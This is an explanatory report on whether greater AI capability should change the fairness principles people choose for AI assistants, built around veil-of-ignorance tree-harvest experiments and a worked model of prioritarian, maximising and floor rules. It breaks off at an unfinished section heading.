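# Does AI capability change the principles people want AI to follow?

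## What the question asks, and the ideas it rests on

Companies that build AI systems give them rules to follow, and researchers have begun to ask the public what those rules should be. A system that serves several people at once needs a rule for whom to help first, and the rule people want may depend on how much the system can do. Suppose four people harvest trees, each on a separate field. Some fields are dense and others sparse, so on their own the four bring in 10, 20, 30 and 40 trees. They then get an AI assistant that can add 20 or 30 trees to the group's 100. Someone has to tell it whether to help the people on the sparse fields or work wherever it will collect the most. Now suppose they get a different assistant, which can multiply the whole harvest by ten. This report asks whether people would want the second assistant to follow the same principle as the first.

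It isn't obvious that the principles people want AI to follow should change as AI becomes more capable, or in which direction. But developers already treat this as a practical matter. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave, and *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists greater capabilities among the reasons the document has changed since 2024. Whether the public would want its own choice of rules to change for that reason is a separate question.

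### Rules for the AI and rules about AI

A principle for AI conduct is a general rule for an AI system to follow when it acts, such as "help whoever is worst off". A policy on AI is a rule that people or governments impose on building or using AI, such as compulsory testing, a pause or a ban. A single law can involve both. If a parliament requires companies to build systems that never deceive their users, the requirement is a policy and "never deceive your user" is a principle for AI conduct.

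We can infer little about how a person wants AI to behave from whether they want it regulated. Someone who wants superhuman AI banned and someone who opposes all regulation may agree that such a system, if built, ought to help the worst-off. So if support for regulation grew as AI became more capable, that alone would not show whether people also wanted AI to follow different principles.

Most polling on AI asks about policy or general attitudes, and far fewer surveys ask how AI itself should behave. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) reviews this research, drawing on a database of 1,872 survey items from 218 studies. It identifies six themes: awareness and use of AI, general attitudes, risks and benefits, regulation and governance, particular applications, and differences between groups. The rules an AI should follow are not a separate theme. Most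 of the items also ask about "AI" in general, which leaves each respondent to imagine how capable it is. The review concentrates on North America and Europe, and its database stops at 2023, so it misses some newer work, such as OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), which surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide on how the company's models should behave. Respondents largely agreed with OpenAI's Model Spec, and the company changed parts of it where they did not.

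### What "more capable" can mean

Capability level means how much an AI system can do, and it has at least four parts. The simplest is output, such as the number of trees an assistant brings in or scans a diagnostic program reads in a day. Accuracy is how often the system gets things right. It can fall while output rises, as when a program reads ten times as many scans but misreads a larger share of them.

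Another part of capability is the range of tasks a system can do. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov. But Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) pointed out in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* that it could not readily take on other kinds of problems without substantial reprogramming by people. The last part is performance relative to people, which depends on who is chosen for the comparison. A program that reads 90% of scans correctly may be more accurate than a trainee but less accurate than a senior radiologist.

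Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind drew a similar line in their 2023 framework "Levels of AGI" (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI with the breadth of human abilities). Their definitions, which *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) reproduces, separate performance, meaning how a system compares with people on a given task, from generality, meaning the range of tasks on which it reaches a set standard. Performance runs from "emerging" to "superhuman", and the framework grades autonomy on a third axis, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) explains. Output and accuracy would both count towards performance in this framework, but they need separating here because they give people different reasons to change their minds. A larger output means more to share out, while better accuracy makes it more reasonable to rely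 on the system's judgement. If the system outperforms the humans who would otherwise decide, people may see less reason to overrule it. A system that is strong across many tasks could also become a danger to everyone, including people who never had a share in its output.

Autonomy is how far a system acts or decides without a person's approval, and it is distinct from capability. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) treat it as a choice developers make. They describe one imaginary agent, with a fixed model, tools and request, at five levels of autonomy, from one where the user plans and calls on the agent for help to one where the user only observes. A very capable agent that must consult its user before every action has less autonomy than a weak one that runs unattended on a simple task.

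Requiring human authorisation can greatly change what people find acceptable. A survey by Morgan and colleagues (2020), which Dreksler and colleagues cite, asked Americans about missiles that search for and destroy enemy targets in war zones. When a human had to authorise their use, 72% of respondents found it ethically permissible. Without that authorisation, 17% did.

In practice, capability and autonomy are separate but tend to rise together. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the longest stretches of uninterrupted work by Claude Code, the company's programming agent, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026 (these are the top 0.1% of stretches). The growth was smooth across model releases, whereas it should have jumped with new models if capability alone had caused it. Users also gave the agent more freedom as they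 got used to it. Newer users let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The length of a stretch is a rough measure of autonomy, since a better model may finish sooner. But among Anthropic staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. People who see capability and autonomy rise together will probably assume that a very capable AI in a survey question also acts alone.

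How dangerous a system is also depends on more than its capability. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, add efficacy, the power to affect the surroundings, which depends partly on where people use the system. In their example, a financial adviser that can carry out trades worth millions has more efficacy than one that can only recommend trades, though both could run on the same underlying model.

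### Why the parts need separate tests

Suppose a survey asks half of its respondents which principle a present-day chatbot should follow, and the other half which principle a superintelligent AI should follow. In the first group, 65% choose helping the worst-off, and in the second, 45% do. The superintelligent AI produces more, makes fewer errors, covers more tasks and outperforms every human, and most respondents will also picture it as autonomous and possibly dangerous. Any one of these differences, or a combination, could explain the 20-point gap. Finding no gap would be just as hard to interpret, because the AI's greater output might move people ten points towards helping the worst-off while fear of the system moves them ten points away.

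To separate the effects of these features, researchers can change one and hold the rest fixed, or vary them all independently. A conjoint experiment varies them all. Respondents choose between profiles whose features are set at random, and researchers estimate the weight of each feature from the combined choices. With the four parts of capability plus autonomy, each at a low or high setting, there are 2⁵ = 32 possible profiles. This design can also detect interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. For example, accuracy might matter little when a person approves every step, but a great deal when nobody does.

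Some combinations of output, accuracy and autonomy make no sense, such as an AI that outperforms every expert but is usually wrong. Respondents also make assumptions about whatever a description leaves out, so researchers who want to vary only output have to state the accuracy and autonomy as well.

### Choosing without knowing one's place

Anyone who knows which field they hold has an obvious reason to prefer one instruction over the other. The veil of ignorance removes that reason by having people choose a principle without knowing which position in the group they will hold. The American philosopher John Rawls devised it as a thought experiment about the basic institutions of a just society. As Davies explains in *John Rawls and the "Veil of Ignorance"*, Rawls's choosers do not know their sex, race, wealth or talents, how their own society works, or what they themselves value in life. They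 still want to do well, but they cannot bend the rules in their own favour because they do not know which rules would favour them.

In the tree harvest, the assistant could follow either of two conflicting principles. Under the prioritarian principle, it should help the worst off, here the people who start with the sparse fields. Under the maximising principle, it should produce the largest total, whoever receives it. The numbers below are invented and assume that the assistant collects more trees in dense fields.

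| | Field 1 | Field 2 | Field 3 | Field 4 | Total | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 100 | 25 | 10 |
| Prioritarian principle | 22 | 28 | 30 | 40 | 120 | 30 | 22 |
| Maximising principle | 10 | 20 | 42 | 56 | 128 | 32 | 10 |

Rawls expected people behind the veil to use maximin, the decision rule that picks the option whose worst outcome is best. The worst outcome is 22 trees under the prioritarian principle and 10 under the maximising one, so a maximin chooser picks the prioritarian principle. Rawls thought it reasonable to play safe because people behind the veil don't know how likely they are to end up in any given position.

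The economist John Harsanyi rejected this. He thought people who know nothing about their position should treat each one as equally likely. With four positions, the expected harvest is then the average of the four outcomes, which is 30 trees under the prioritarian principle and 32 under the maximising one. In a group of fixed size, the principle with the highest average also has the highest total, so someone who reasons this way and cares only about trees chooses the maximising principle.

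Rawls and Harsanyi mainly disagree about whether people who don't know which position they will hold can assume that each is equally likely. In a game that randomly assigns players to one of four known fields, they clearly can, because each field has a one-in-four chance. Such an experiment hides much less from people than Rawls's veil of ignorance does, and its conditions suit Harsanyi's reasoning better than Rawls's.

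A second difficulty is that Harsanyi's chooser averages welfare, and ten extra trees may add more welfare for someone who has ten than for someone who has forty. If welfare grows with the square root of the harvest, average welfare is about 5.45 under the prioritarian principle and 5.40 under the maximising one, so Harsanyi's chooser switches to the prioritarian principle. Choosing that principle behind a veil therefore does not show that people reason as Rawls thought. They may be avoiding risk, averaging welfare, or choosing what they think is fair.

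### Where the question comes from

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, proposed in 2020 that people could use the veil of ignorance to select principles for AI. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, including Gabriel, tested the idea in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (2023) with five online studies built around a tree harvest. In four of the five, people behind the veil chose the prioritarian principle more often than people who knew their position. They list things that future research might vary, including the field of application, such as healthcare or education, and whether one of the parties owns the AI. The ownership question recalls Robert Nozick's objection to Rawls that a fair-looking distribution can ignore how people came to own things. The last item on the list is "what overall level of capability the AI system possesses".

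The researchers do not define a level of capability or predict how it would affect people's choices. They did test other factors separately. In one study, they changed only what participants knew about the rest of the group, telling them that the other players were bots. In another, they changed only the wording, replacing the descriptions of the two principles with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B". They did not run a study that changed only the assistant's strength.

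The three works cited for the idea of a capability level are about quite different things. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) distinguishes "weak" AI, a useful tool for studying the mind, from "strong" AI, a computer that really has a mind. His best-known example is a man who knows no Chinese but follows English instructions for matching Chinese symbols. The man's answers pass for those of a native speaker, though he understands none of them. So two systems could match in output and accuracy even if one is weak AI and the other is strong. Adams and colleagues describe a graded path from the abilities of an infant to those of an adult, with seven test scenarios along the way, including learning new video games and working through a school reading curriculum. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* describes a level above the human one, an intellect that greatly exceeds people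 in virtually every domain of interest.

Of the three, Adams and colleagues come closest to what this question calls range of tasks, and Bostrom combines range with performance relative to people. Searle's distinction is not a level of capability, although it might sway someone who would refuse to leave a decision to a machine that understands nothing. None of the three treats the size of the output as a level of capability, but it is the part a tree harvest could vary most easily.

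## The experiments in which people chose an AI assistant's principle

The tree harvest is a simplified version of a game that Weidinger and colleagues ran online. They recruited 2,508 people in the United Kingdom through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and analysed the answers of the 2,101 who passed a comprehension test. These studies are the most direct evidence on which principle people choose for an AI when they don't know how it will affect them. But they cover only one level of capability, because the assistant was much the same for everyone.

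### One participant's path through the game

In the first study, each participant read that they were in a group with three other people and "an AI". The other three were really bots. Each of the four had a field, some dense with trees and some sparse. Participants earned a bonus for every tree from their own field, whether they or the AI collected it, but in this version they did no harvesting themselves. They read about the task, made a decision and saw what happened.

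Amy then learns that she will decide how the AI behaves, and that the others will never find out who decided. She can choose between two instructions. "Collect as many trees as possible" sends the AI to the dense fields, where it can gather the most. "Collect trees for the players who are most disadvantaged" at the start sends it to the sparse fields. Bar charts show what each instruction does for the four fields. Amy answers two questions that check her understanding, and earns 25p for each correct answer.

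Amy finds out which field she holds before she chooses if she is in the control group, and after she chooses if she is behind the veil. Everything else is the same for both groups.

Next, Amy sees a bar chart of everyone's harvest, with the AI's contribution marked and an arrow pointing to her own field. She writes an answer to the question "Why did you choose this principle?" She then gets a new field at random and says which principle she would want in another round, though that round never takes place. Finally, she answers questions about her attitude to risk, her politics, her age and her gender. The experiment takes about 11 minutes. The researchers then tell her that her partners were bots and pay her the full harvest bonus of £1.50 whatever she chose, so that nobody loses money by being generous.

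The second study repeated this procedure with nearly four times as many people. The third used a real video game, in which participants steered a figure around a field with the keyboard for 60 seconds while the AI moved between fields and collected trees. They learned what the two principles meant from short videos instead of bar charts. The fourth and fifth studies went back to describing the game instead of having people play it. One openly described the partners as bots, and the other gave only labels for the two principles.

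### How much the veil changed the choice

The table gives the main results as odds ratios, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. A confidence interval is roughly the range of values that fit the data.

| Study | Version of the game | People analysed | Choosing the prioritarian principle, veil against control | Keeping a choice against one's interest, veil against control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
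| 1 | Basic | 209 | 9.3 (2.7 to 37.6) | 8.6 (2.3 to 34.0) |
| 2 | Basic, larger sample | 776 | 2.6 (1.5 to 4.5) | 3.8 (1.9 to 7.7) |
| 3 | Real-time video game | 707 | 2.2 (1.2 to 4.0) | 3.3 (1.1 to 10.5) |
| 4 | Partners known to be bots | 213 | 4.5 (1.4 to 16.8) | No significant difference |
| 5 | Bare labels | 196 | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The odds of choosing the prioritarian principle are the number of people who choose it divided by the number who choose the maximising principle. If 50 out of 100 people in the control group choose the prioritarian principle, the odds are 1. An odds ratio of 2.6 means that the odds behind the veil are 2.6 times as high, so in this example about 72% of people behind the veil would choose the prioritarian principle. An odds ratio of 1 would mean that the veil made no difference.

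The 50% in this example is invented. The researchers' statistical model also accounts for which field each control participant held, so the odds ratios don't convert directly into percentages. A chart in *How can we build human values into AI?*, Gabriel and McKee's (2023) summary for DeepMind's website, shows a likelihood of almost 0.75 of choosing the prioritarian principle behind the veil.

Study 1 had a small sample, and the interval around its estimate of 9.3 is very wide. Studies 2 and 3 had far more participants, and the researchers registered their plans for both in advance. The estimates from these two studies, 2.6 and 2.2, are a better guide to the size of the effect, which is still substantial.

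Study 4 is harder to interpret. The participants knew that no other human could gain or lose, so concern for the other players can't explain why the veil still made them more likely to help the worst-off (a barely significant result, at P = 0.049). Some may have wanted insurance against landing in a sparse field themselves, and others may have applied their usual idea of fairness to the bots out of habit.

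In study 5, the participants saw the same bar charts but no description of either principle, and the veil had no significant effect (P = 0.21). A sample of 196 is too small to show that the effect was zero, but the result suggests that the words "most disadvantaged" contribute to the veil's effect, perhaps because they prompt people to see the choice as a moral one. Gabriel and McKee write that the pattern appeared in all five versions of the game, a stronger claim than the paper's statistics for study 5 support. If wording matters this much, a researcher who describes a stronger AI in more impressive language could change people's answers through the language alone.

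### Whether people kept to their choice

Rawls thought people would stand by principles they had chosen behind the veil of ignorance even once they knew their place in society. Weidinger and colleagues tested a modest version of this, which they call reflective endorsement. It means keeping to an earlier choice after learning that it no longer serves one's own interest. Suppose Amy chose the prioritarian principle, then learned that she had a sparse field and got help. If she is now given a dense field and still picks the prioritarian principle, she has endorsed it against her own interest.

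In study 2, 262 people faced a conflict of this kind, and 96 of them had first chosen behind the veil. The veil made people more likely to keep the prioritarian principle, but not the maximising one. Among those who had started with the prioritarian principle, 66% of the veil group kept it, compared with 30% of the control group. Among those who had started with the maximising principle and now had a sparse field, 29% of the veil group and 33% of the control group kept it.

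Part of the gap between 66% and 30% comes from who was in each group. A control participant with a sparse field may have chosen the prioritarian principle because it benefited them more, and such a person would drop it after moving to a dense field. The veil could therefore produce a gap without strengthening anyone's commitment to the principle.

But that is probably not the whole explanation. Suppose 75% of the veil group in study 2 chose the prioritarian principle, as in Gabriel and McKee's chart. If 66% of them kept it, about half of the veil participants who moved from a sparse field to a dense one chose it both times (0.75 × 0.66 ≈ 0.50). In the control group, that share can't be more than 30%, even if everyone with a sparse field chose the principle at first.

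The test was also easy to pass, because the second round was hypothetical, so participants lost nothing by sticking to a principle, and it came only minutes after the first choice. In study 3, the researchers had to leave 421 of the 707 participants out of this analysis because players' own skill or effort had changed who was ahead. For example, a slow player in a dense field could harvest the least and get no help from a principle meant for the worst-off.

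### The reasons people gave

To find out why the veil had an effect, two raters who didn't know which group each participant was in marked whether each participant's written explanation mentioned fairness, equality or something similar. A third rater settled disagreements. People behind the veil mentioned fairness more often in every study except the one with known bots, where the difference was just short of statistical significance. One person behind the veil wrote, "I figured I might as well make it more fair for everyone."

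The researchers then used Nagelkerke's R² to measure how well different factors predicted the choices of people behind the veil. The measure runs from 0% (no predictive value) to 100% (perfect prediction). In study 1, mentioning fairness scored 51.2%, attitude to risk 6.5%, and the two measures of political orientation 2.5% and 1.0%. Weidinger and colleagues conclude that the veil works mainly by getting people to think about fairness, rather than by making them cautious.

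These figures probably overstate how much fairness explains people's choices. Participants explained their choice after making it and seeing how it had turned out. Someone who has just told an AI to help the disadvantaged is more likely to say "fair" when asked why than someone who asked for as many trees as possible, so the explanation partly repeats the choice. The risk questionnaire asked about general attitudes, so its results were not inflated in this way.

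Study 5 raises another doubt, because with bare labels the veil more than doubled the odds that people would mention fairness but did not significantly change which principle they chose. People who think about fairness may still choose different principles if they disagree about what is fair. An earlier experiment by Schildberg-Hörisch, which Weidinger and colleagues cite, gives better evidence that concern for others plays a part. Caution alone would have led people behind a veil to make the same choice whether their decision affected others or only themselves, but they gave more priority to the worst-off when it affected others.

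The low scores for politics are easier to accept because there is no evidence that they depend on the wording of an explanation. They suggest that, at least when the subject was trees, left-wing and right-wing participants made similar choices.

### What the game held fixed

In the descriptive versions, the assistant would collect fixed amounts, shown in bar charts. In study 3, the assistant followed one of four set paths for each principle. The researchers varied the path only to keep the quirks of any one from affecting the results.

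Other parts of capability stayed fixed too. The assistant never made a mistake about whom to help. Its only task was collecting trees, which only added to people's harvests, so it posed no danger to anyone. In study 3 it could cross the boundaries between fields, unlike the human players, but this advantage was the same for everyone. Its autonomy did not vary either, since it always carried out its instruction without asking for approval.

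In his original proposal, *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), Gabriel thought people behind the veil would probably choose different principles for different forms of AI, just as they would for individuals, companies and states. He also thought that some principles might appeal to them across a wide range of technologies, and that their concerns would push them towards egalitarian or prioritarian ones. The harvesting studies support the second idea for one kind of assistant, but they can't test the first because they didn't include another kind to compare it with.

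The choice of principles was narrow as well. Participants could not ask the AI to help everyone equally, or to bring everyone up to a minimum and then maximise the total (a floor rule). Someone who wanted either of these had to choose the closer of the two options, which was probably the prioritarian one. The trade-off was also limited to one kind of case, and a person who would give up eight trees from the total to help the worst-off might not give up eighty.

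The low stakes raise a similar concern, because people who can gain at most £1.50 from the harvest can easily afford to be fair. The stakes can't explain the difference between the veil and control groups, since both played for the same money, but people might choose differently for an AI that affected their income or medical care.

The deception about the partners matters less, because the veil also changed people's choices in study 4, where the researchers told them the truth. Some people may well have suspected that the other players weren't real, since everyone in the sample had completed at least 200 earlier studies on Prolific.

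All the participants lived in the United Kingdom. Weidinger and Gabriel told the magazine Nautilus that the work was a proof of concept with a fairly small number of online participants, and that such experiments could not replace democratic ways of choosing principles for AI. They also expected people's views on AI to change, which would mean asking them repeatedly.

### When the veil favours the greater good

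*Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019) reported results that seem to show the opposite. In seven experiments with 6,261 people, reasoning behind a veil of ignorance made participants more willing to do whatever produced the most good overall. In one case, a self-driving car heading for nine pedestrians can either stay on course and kill them or swerve into a wall and kill its only passenger.

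The participants in the veil group first imagined that they had a one in ten chance of being the passenger and a nine in ten chance of being a pedestrian, and said what they would want for themselves. They then judged the same case without the veil. They were more favourable to a car that saves the nine pedestrians than people in the control groups were, including one group that had imagined the reversed odds. The researchers found similar shifts in a medical dilemma, in a real choice between a more and a less effective charity, and in the footbridge dilemma, where pushing one person in front of a runaway trolley would save five.

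An earlier conference abstract, *Veil of Ignorance Increases Utilitarian Moral Judgment* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2017), described such findings as "contrary to the Rawlsian account". *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good*, by Greene, Huang and Bazerman, later argued that the findings support consequentialism, the family of moral theories that judge actions by their results.

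The conflict with Rawls is weaker than this suggests. In the life-and-death cases, somebody dies whatever the car does, so the worst outcome is the same under both options and Rawls's maximin rule doesn't favour either. A person who follows maximin and breaks ties by the number of people saved will want the car to swerve, but will also choose the prioritarian principle in the tree harvest, where the two instructions leave the worst-off with different amounts.

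In a later pair of studies, *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Mitigates Self-Serving Bias*, Huang, Bernhard and colleagues asked 414 people, and then another 1,276, whether a hospital's last ventilator should go to a 65-year-old who arrived first or a 25-year-old who came moments later. Either patient would live to 80 if saved. Reasoning behind the veil of ignorance shifted people towards saving the younger patient, and it reversed the opposition of older participants. Saving the younger patient serves the greater good, because it gains 55 years of life instead of 15. It also avoids the worst outcome, dying at 25 rather than at 65. Maximin and maximising again favour the same choice, so the result doesn't show which of them people were using.

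Another objection to the self-driving car experiment is that a nine in ten chance of being a pedestrian gives people a selfish reason to save the pedestrians. Martin, Kusev and colleagues (2021) raised it in *Moral Decision Making*, according to Bruno, Spoto and colleagues (2023) in *Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance*. People do have that reason, but Harsanyi's version of the veil is supposed to work this way. It gives them an equal chance of being each of the ten people involved, so the larger group gets more weight. In a separate experiment, Martin, Kusev and Van Schaik used even odds, and the veil still made people more likely to favour saving the greater number.

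Bruno and colleagues came closer to testing the two rules directly against each other. They asked 239 people in Italy to choose among three ways for a car to behave in a case with one passenger and three pedestrians. The table shows each person's percentage chance of survival, followed by the share of participants who chose each option from behind two kinds of veil. Behind both veils, participants did not know which of the four people they would be. Behind the first, they saw only the four survival chances. Behind the second, they also saw which chance belonged to the passenger and which to each pedestrian.

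| The car's behaviour | Passenger | Pedestrian 1 | Pedestrian 2 | Pedestrian 3 | Average | Lowest | Chose it, roles hidden | Chose it, roles shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect the passenger | 99 | 1 | 1 | 99 | 50 | 1 | 4% | 6% |
| Save the most people | 1 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 74.5 | 1 | 64% | 52% |
| Maximin | 42 | 38 | 38 | 90 | 52 | 38 | 33% | 42% |

Most people chose the highest average chance of survival. But when roles were hidden, a third chose maximin, accepting a much lower average (52% instead of 74.5%) so that nobody would face almost certain death. That share rose to two-fifths when the chances were assigned to a passenger and pedestrians, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Everyone saw the version with hidden roles first, so the order may have contributed to the rise. The rise is still consistent with study 5 of the harvesting game, where people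 also seemed to respond differently to bare figures than to a description of who needed help.

Two other differences help explain why the tree harvest favours the worst-off and the car cases favour the greater number. One is that the AI in the harvest distributes benefits, while the car distributes harm. According to *Utilitarianism in minimal-group decision making is less common than equality-based morality*, people tend to insist on equality when they share out benefits, even at a cost to the total, but they favour the best total considerably more when an equal split would increase the overall harm. The other is that Huang, Greene and Bazerman told people to think about their own interests and gave them the exact odds, which encourages them to calculate an average as Harsanyi would. Weidinger and colleagues gave no such instruction.

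In both lines of research, the veil seems to reduce the influence of people's own position, but it doesn't give them a shared idea of fairness. In a laboratory experiment by Michael Kurschilgen, described in UniDistance's *Moralisches Bewusstsein polarisiert Fairnessurteile*, participants who stated their moral views behind a veil behaved less selfishly afterwards, but their judgements of what was fair moved further apart, in line with the ideals they already held. Whether the veil favours the worst-off or the total therefore depends on what people already think is fair and on how each option would affect different people. A more capable AI could change those effects without changing what people think is fair.

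### Replications and extensions

The harvesting studies don't appear to have a published replication with human participants, although the researchers have made their data and code public. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026) repeats a different experiment, Frohlich and Oppenheimer's veil experiment, with AI agents in place of the participants. In the original, 34 groups of five students ranked several principles for distributing income, practised choosing between them for real money, and then had to agree unanimously on one. The AI agents' judgements could differ from the students', and they varied with the underlying model and the language of the discussion.

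Dong, Ma and colleagues found similar variation when they gave veil-of-ignorance surveys to four open-source language models. Phi4's answers leaned towards equality, while gemma3's were more likely to favour the total or accept risk. Simulated participants are a poor substitute for people on this question because switching models could change the answer.

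## How a stronger AI alters the choice between the worst-off and the total

Suppose four people harvest 2, 4, 8 and 10 trees on their own, 24 in all. Their AI assistant has k units of effort to spend. Each unit adds one tree in a poor field or r trees in a rich one, where the trees stand closer together. Under the prioritarian principle, the assistant works only in the two poor fields, and under the maximising principle, only in the two rich ones. Either way, it splits its effort equally between the two fields. This example was invented for this report, but the pairing follows the video-game version of Weidinger and colleagues' harvesting study, in which the assistant mainly helped either the two worse-placed players or the two better-placed ones.

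The letters k and r stand for two ways an AI can improve. A higher k means the assistant gets more done in every field, as if the group had hired more assistants of the same kind. A higher r means it has become better at harvesting rich fields but not poor ones. An upgrade can also lower r, for instance if the assistant learns to find scattered trees faster. If r fell below 1, the assistant would collect the most by working in the poor fields, and both principles would lead to the same behavior.

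With r = 2, a weak and a fairly strong assistant produce these harvests:

| Strength | Principle | Field 1 | Field 2 | Field 3 | Field 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 4 | Prioritarian | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 28 |
| k = 4 | Maximising | 2 | 4 | 12 | 14 | 32 |
| k = 20 | Prioritarian | 12 | 14 | 8 | 10 | 44 |
| k = 20 | Maximising | 2 | 4 | 28 | 30 | 64 |

### Which principle each chooser picks

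Someone behind the veil who wants the highest average harvest picks the maximising principle whenever r exceeds 1. Its advantage is (r − 1)k/4 trees per person, which in the table is one tree at k = 4 and five at k = 20. A stronger AI therefore gives this person more reason to pick the maximising principle, but they would pick it with a weaker AI too.

A maximin chooser doesn't switch either, and picks the prioritarian principle at every k. The lowest harvest under that principle is always more than 2 trees, which is the lowest harvest under the maximising principle however strong the assistant is.

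Most people probably fall between these two, because an extra tree matters more to someone who has few. Logarithmic utility is a common way to express this. It treats every doubling of a harvest as equally valuable, so going from 2 trees to 4 counts as much as going from 10 to 20. Adding up logarithms gives the same ranking as multiplying the harvests, so this chooser prefers whichever principle yields the larger product. Writing x for k/2, the amount of effort each field receives, the two products are:

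- prioritarian: (2 + x)(4 + x) × 8 × 10
- maximising: 2 × 4 × (8 + rx)(10 + rx)

Multiplying out the two products and cancelling what they share shows that the chooser prefers the prioritarian principle when (10 − r²)x + (60 − 18r) is positive. For a very weak assistant, x is close to zero, so the sign depends on 60 − 18r, which turns negative above r ≈ 3.33. For a very strong one, the sign depends on 10 − r², which turns negative above r ≈ 3.16. The chooser therefore picks the prioritarian principle at every k when r is below 3.16, and the maximising one at every k when r is above 3.33. The assistant's strength changes the choice only when r is between these values. At r = 3.2, for example, the chooser switches from the prioritarian to the maximising principle at k = 20, where the harvests are 12, 14, 8 and 10 under the prioritarian principle and 2, 4, 40 and 42 under the maximising one,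 and both products are 13,440.

| Chooser | Choice with a weak AI | Choice with a very strong AI |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average, r above 1 | Maximising | Maximising |
| Maximin | Prioritarian | Prioritarian |
| Logarithmic utility, r = 2 | Prioritarian | Prioritarian |
| Logarithmic utility, r = 3.2 | Prioritarian | Maximising (above k = 20) |
| Logarithmic utility, r = 4 | Maximising | Maximising |

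For these choosers, relative efficiency matters more than size. Raising r from 2 to 4 reverses the logarithmic chooser's decision at every strength, while a hundredfold increase in k usually doesn't change it. Experimenters who describe an AI as "ten times more powerful" therefore omit the more important number unless they also say where the extra power is useful.

This result depends on how quickly extra trees lose their value. If welfare grows with the square root of the harvest, a gentler curve, a stronger AI can reverse the choice anywhere between r = 1 and r ≈ 1.8. At r = 1.5, the chooser moves to the maximising principle at about k = 19. With a much steeper curve, where welfare is minus one divided by the harvest, the chooser instead picks the prioritarian principle at any r once k passes about 2.1, because no harvest in the rich fields, however large, can make up for leaving someone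 with 2 trees. So the direction in which a stronger AI should push people depends on what the harvest is worth to them, and the curve is probably steeper for medicine than for a small cash bonus.

### When the worst-off change places

Weidinger and colleagues describe their prioritarian principle as maximising the lowest outcome in the group, but their participants saw an instruction to help the players who are most disadvantaged "at the start of the round". The two are much the same when the assistant is weak, but they differ when it is strong, because the players who started last no longer finish last.

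In the example, the second player catches up with the third at k = 8, when each has 8 trees, and then passes them. The first player catches up with the third at k = 12 and passes the fourth at k = 16. From then on, both players who started behind are ahead of both who started in front. At k = 60 the harvests are 32, 34, 8 and 10. The third player is now the worst off, and the assistant gives that player nothing because it is doing exactly what the instruction says. Past k = 12, extra strength does not raise the lowest harvest.

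An assistant told to help whoever has the least at each moment would behave differently. If it can divide its effort as it likes, it would bring the harvests to 8, 8, 8 and 10 at k = 10, and everyone would have 10 at k = 15, with r = 2. It would then keep all four level, reaching 25 trees each at k = 60. That total of 100 is higher than the 84 trees under the study's wording, because the assistant also works in the rich fields, where the same effort adds more trees. Anyone behind the veil who cares about either the average or the lowest harvest should prefer this version.

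The choosers Rawls imagined would not object to the change of places itself. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains, they feel no envy and care about how much they have, not how it compares with what others have. They could still object that somebody stays at 8 trees while the assistant adds more for people with 30. Real participants may also mind the change of places, particularly if they think the holders of the rich fields are entitled to them. In any case, a person who chose "help the most disadvantaged" with modest help in mind hasn't clearly agreed to what that instruction does at k = 60.

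### A floor first, then the total

A floor rule brings everyone up to a set minimum and then maximises the total. Suppose the minimum is 6 trees, and the assistant can divide its effort between the two poor fields according to need. The first player is 4 trees short and the second is 2 short, so bringing both up to the minimum takes 6 units of effort. If the assistant has k units in total, all of them go to the poor fields up to k = 6. That share falls to 60% at k = 10 and 10% at k = 60.

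The weak assistant would spend all its time on the poor and the strong one nearly all its time on the rich, even though both follow the same principle. An observer could easily conclude that someone had changed the principle. Survey answers could be misread in the same way. If people want a present-day system to concentrate on the worst-off and a far stronger one to produce as much as it can, they may be applying the same floor rule to both.

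The table compares four rules at k = 60 and r = 2.

| Rule | Field 1 | Field 2 | Field 3 | Field 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help those disadvantaged at the start | 32 | 34 | 8 | 10 | 84 |
| Help whoever has the least at each moment | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 100 |
| Floor of 6, then the total | 6 | 6 | 62 | 64 | 138 |
| Maximise the total | 2 | 4 | 68 | 70 | 144 |

Compared with maximising, the floor leaves the group with 6(r − 1) fewer trees, which is 6 here, however strong the assistant becomes. The prioritarian principle leaves it with k(r − 1) fewer, a loss that grows with the assistant's strength, k, and reaches 60 trees at k = 60. A stronger AI therefore makes a fixed floor look more attractive to anyone who cares about the total. It also makes the floor look less generous, since a floor of 6 trees is half the average harvest of 12 at k = 15 but about a sixth of the average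 at k = 60.

People might respond by raising the floor as output grows. If they set it at half the average harvest (again with r = 2), the poor fields receive exactly 40% of the assistant's effort at every strength from k = 5 upwards. So whether a stronger AI shifts effort away from the poor fields under a floor rule depends on whether the floor is a fixed amount or a share of the group's harvest.

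### What groups chose when they could have a floor

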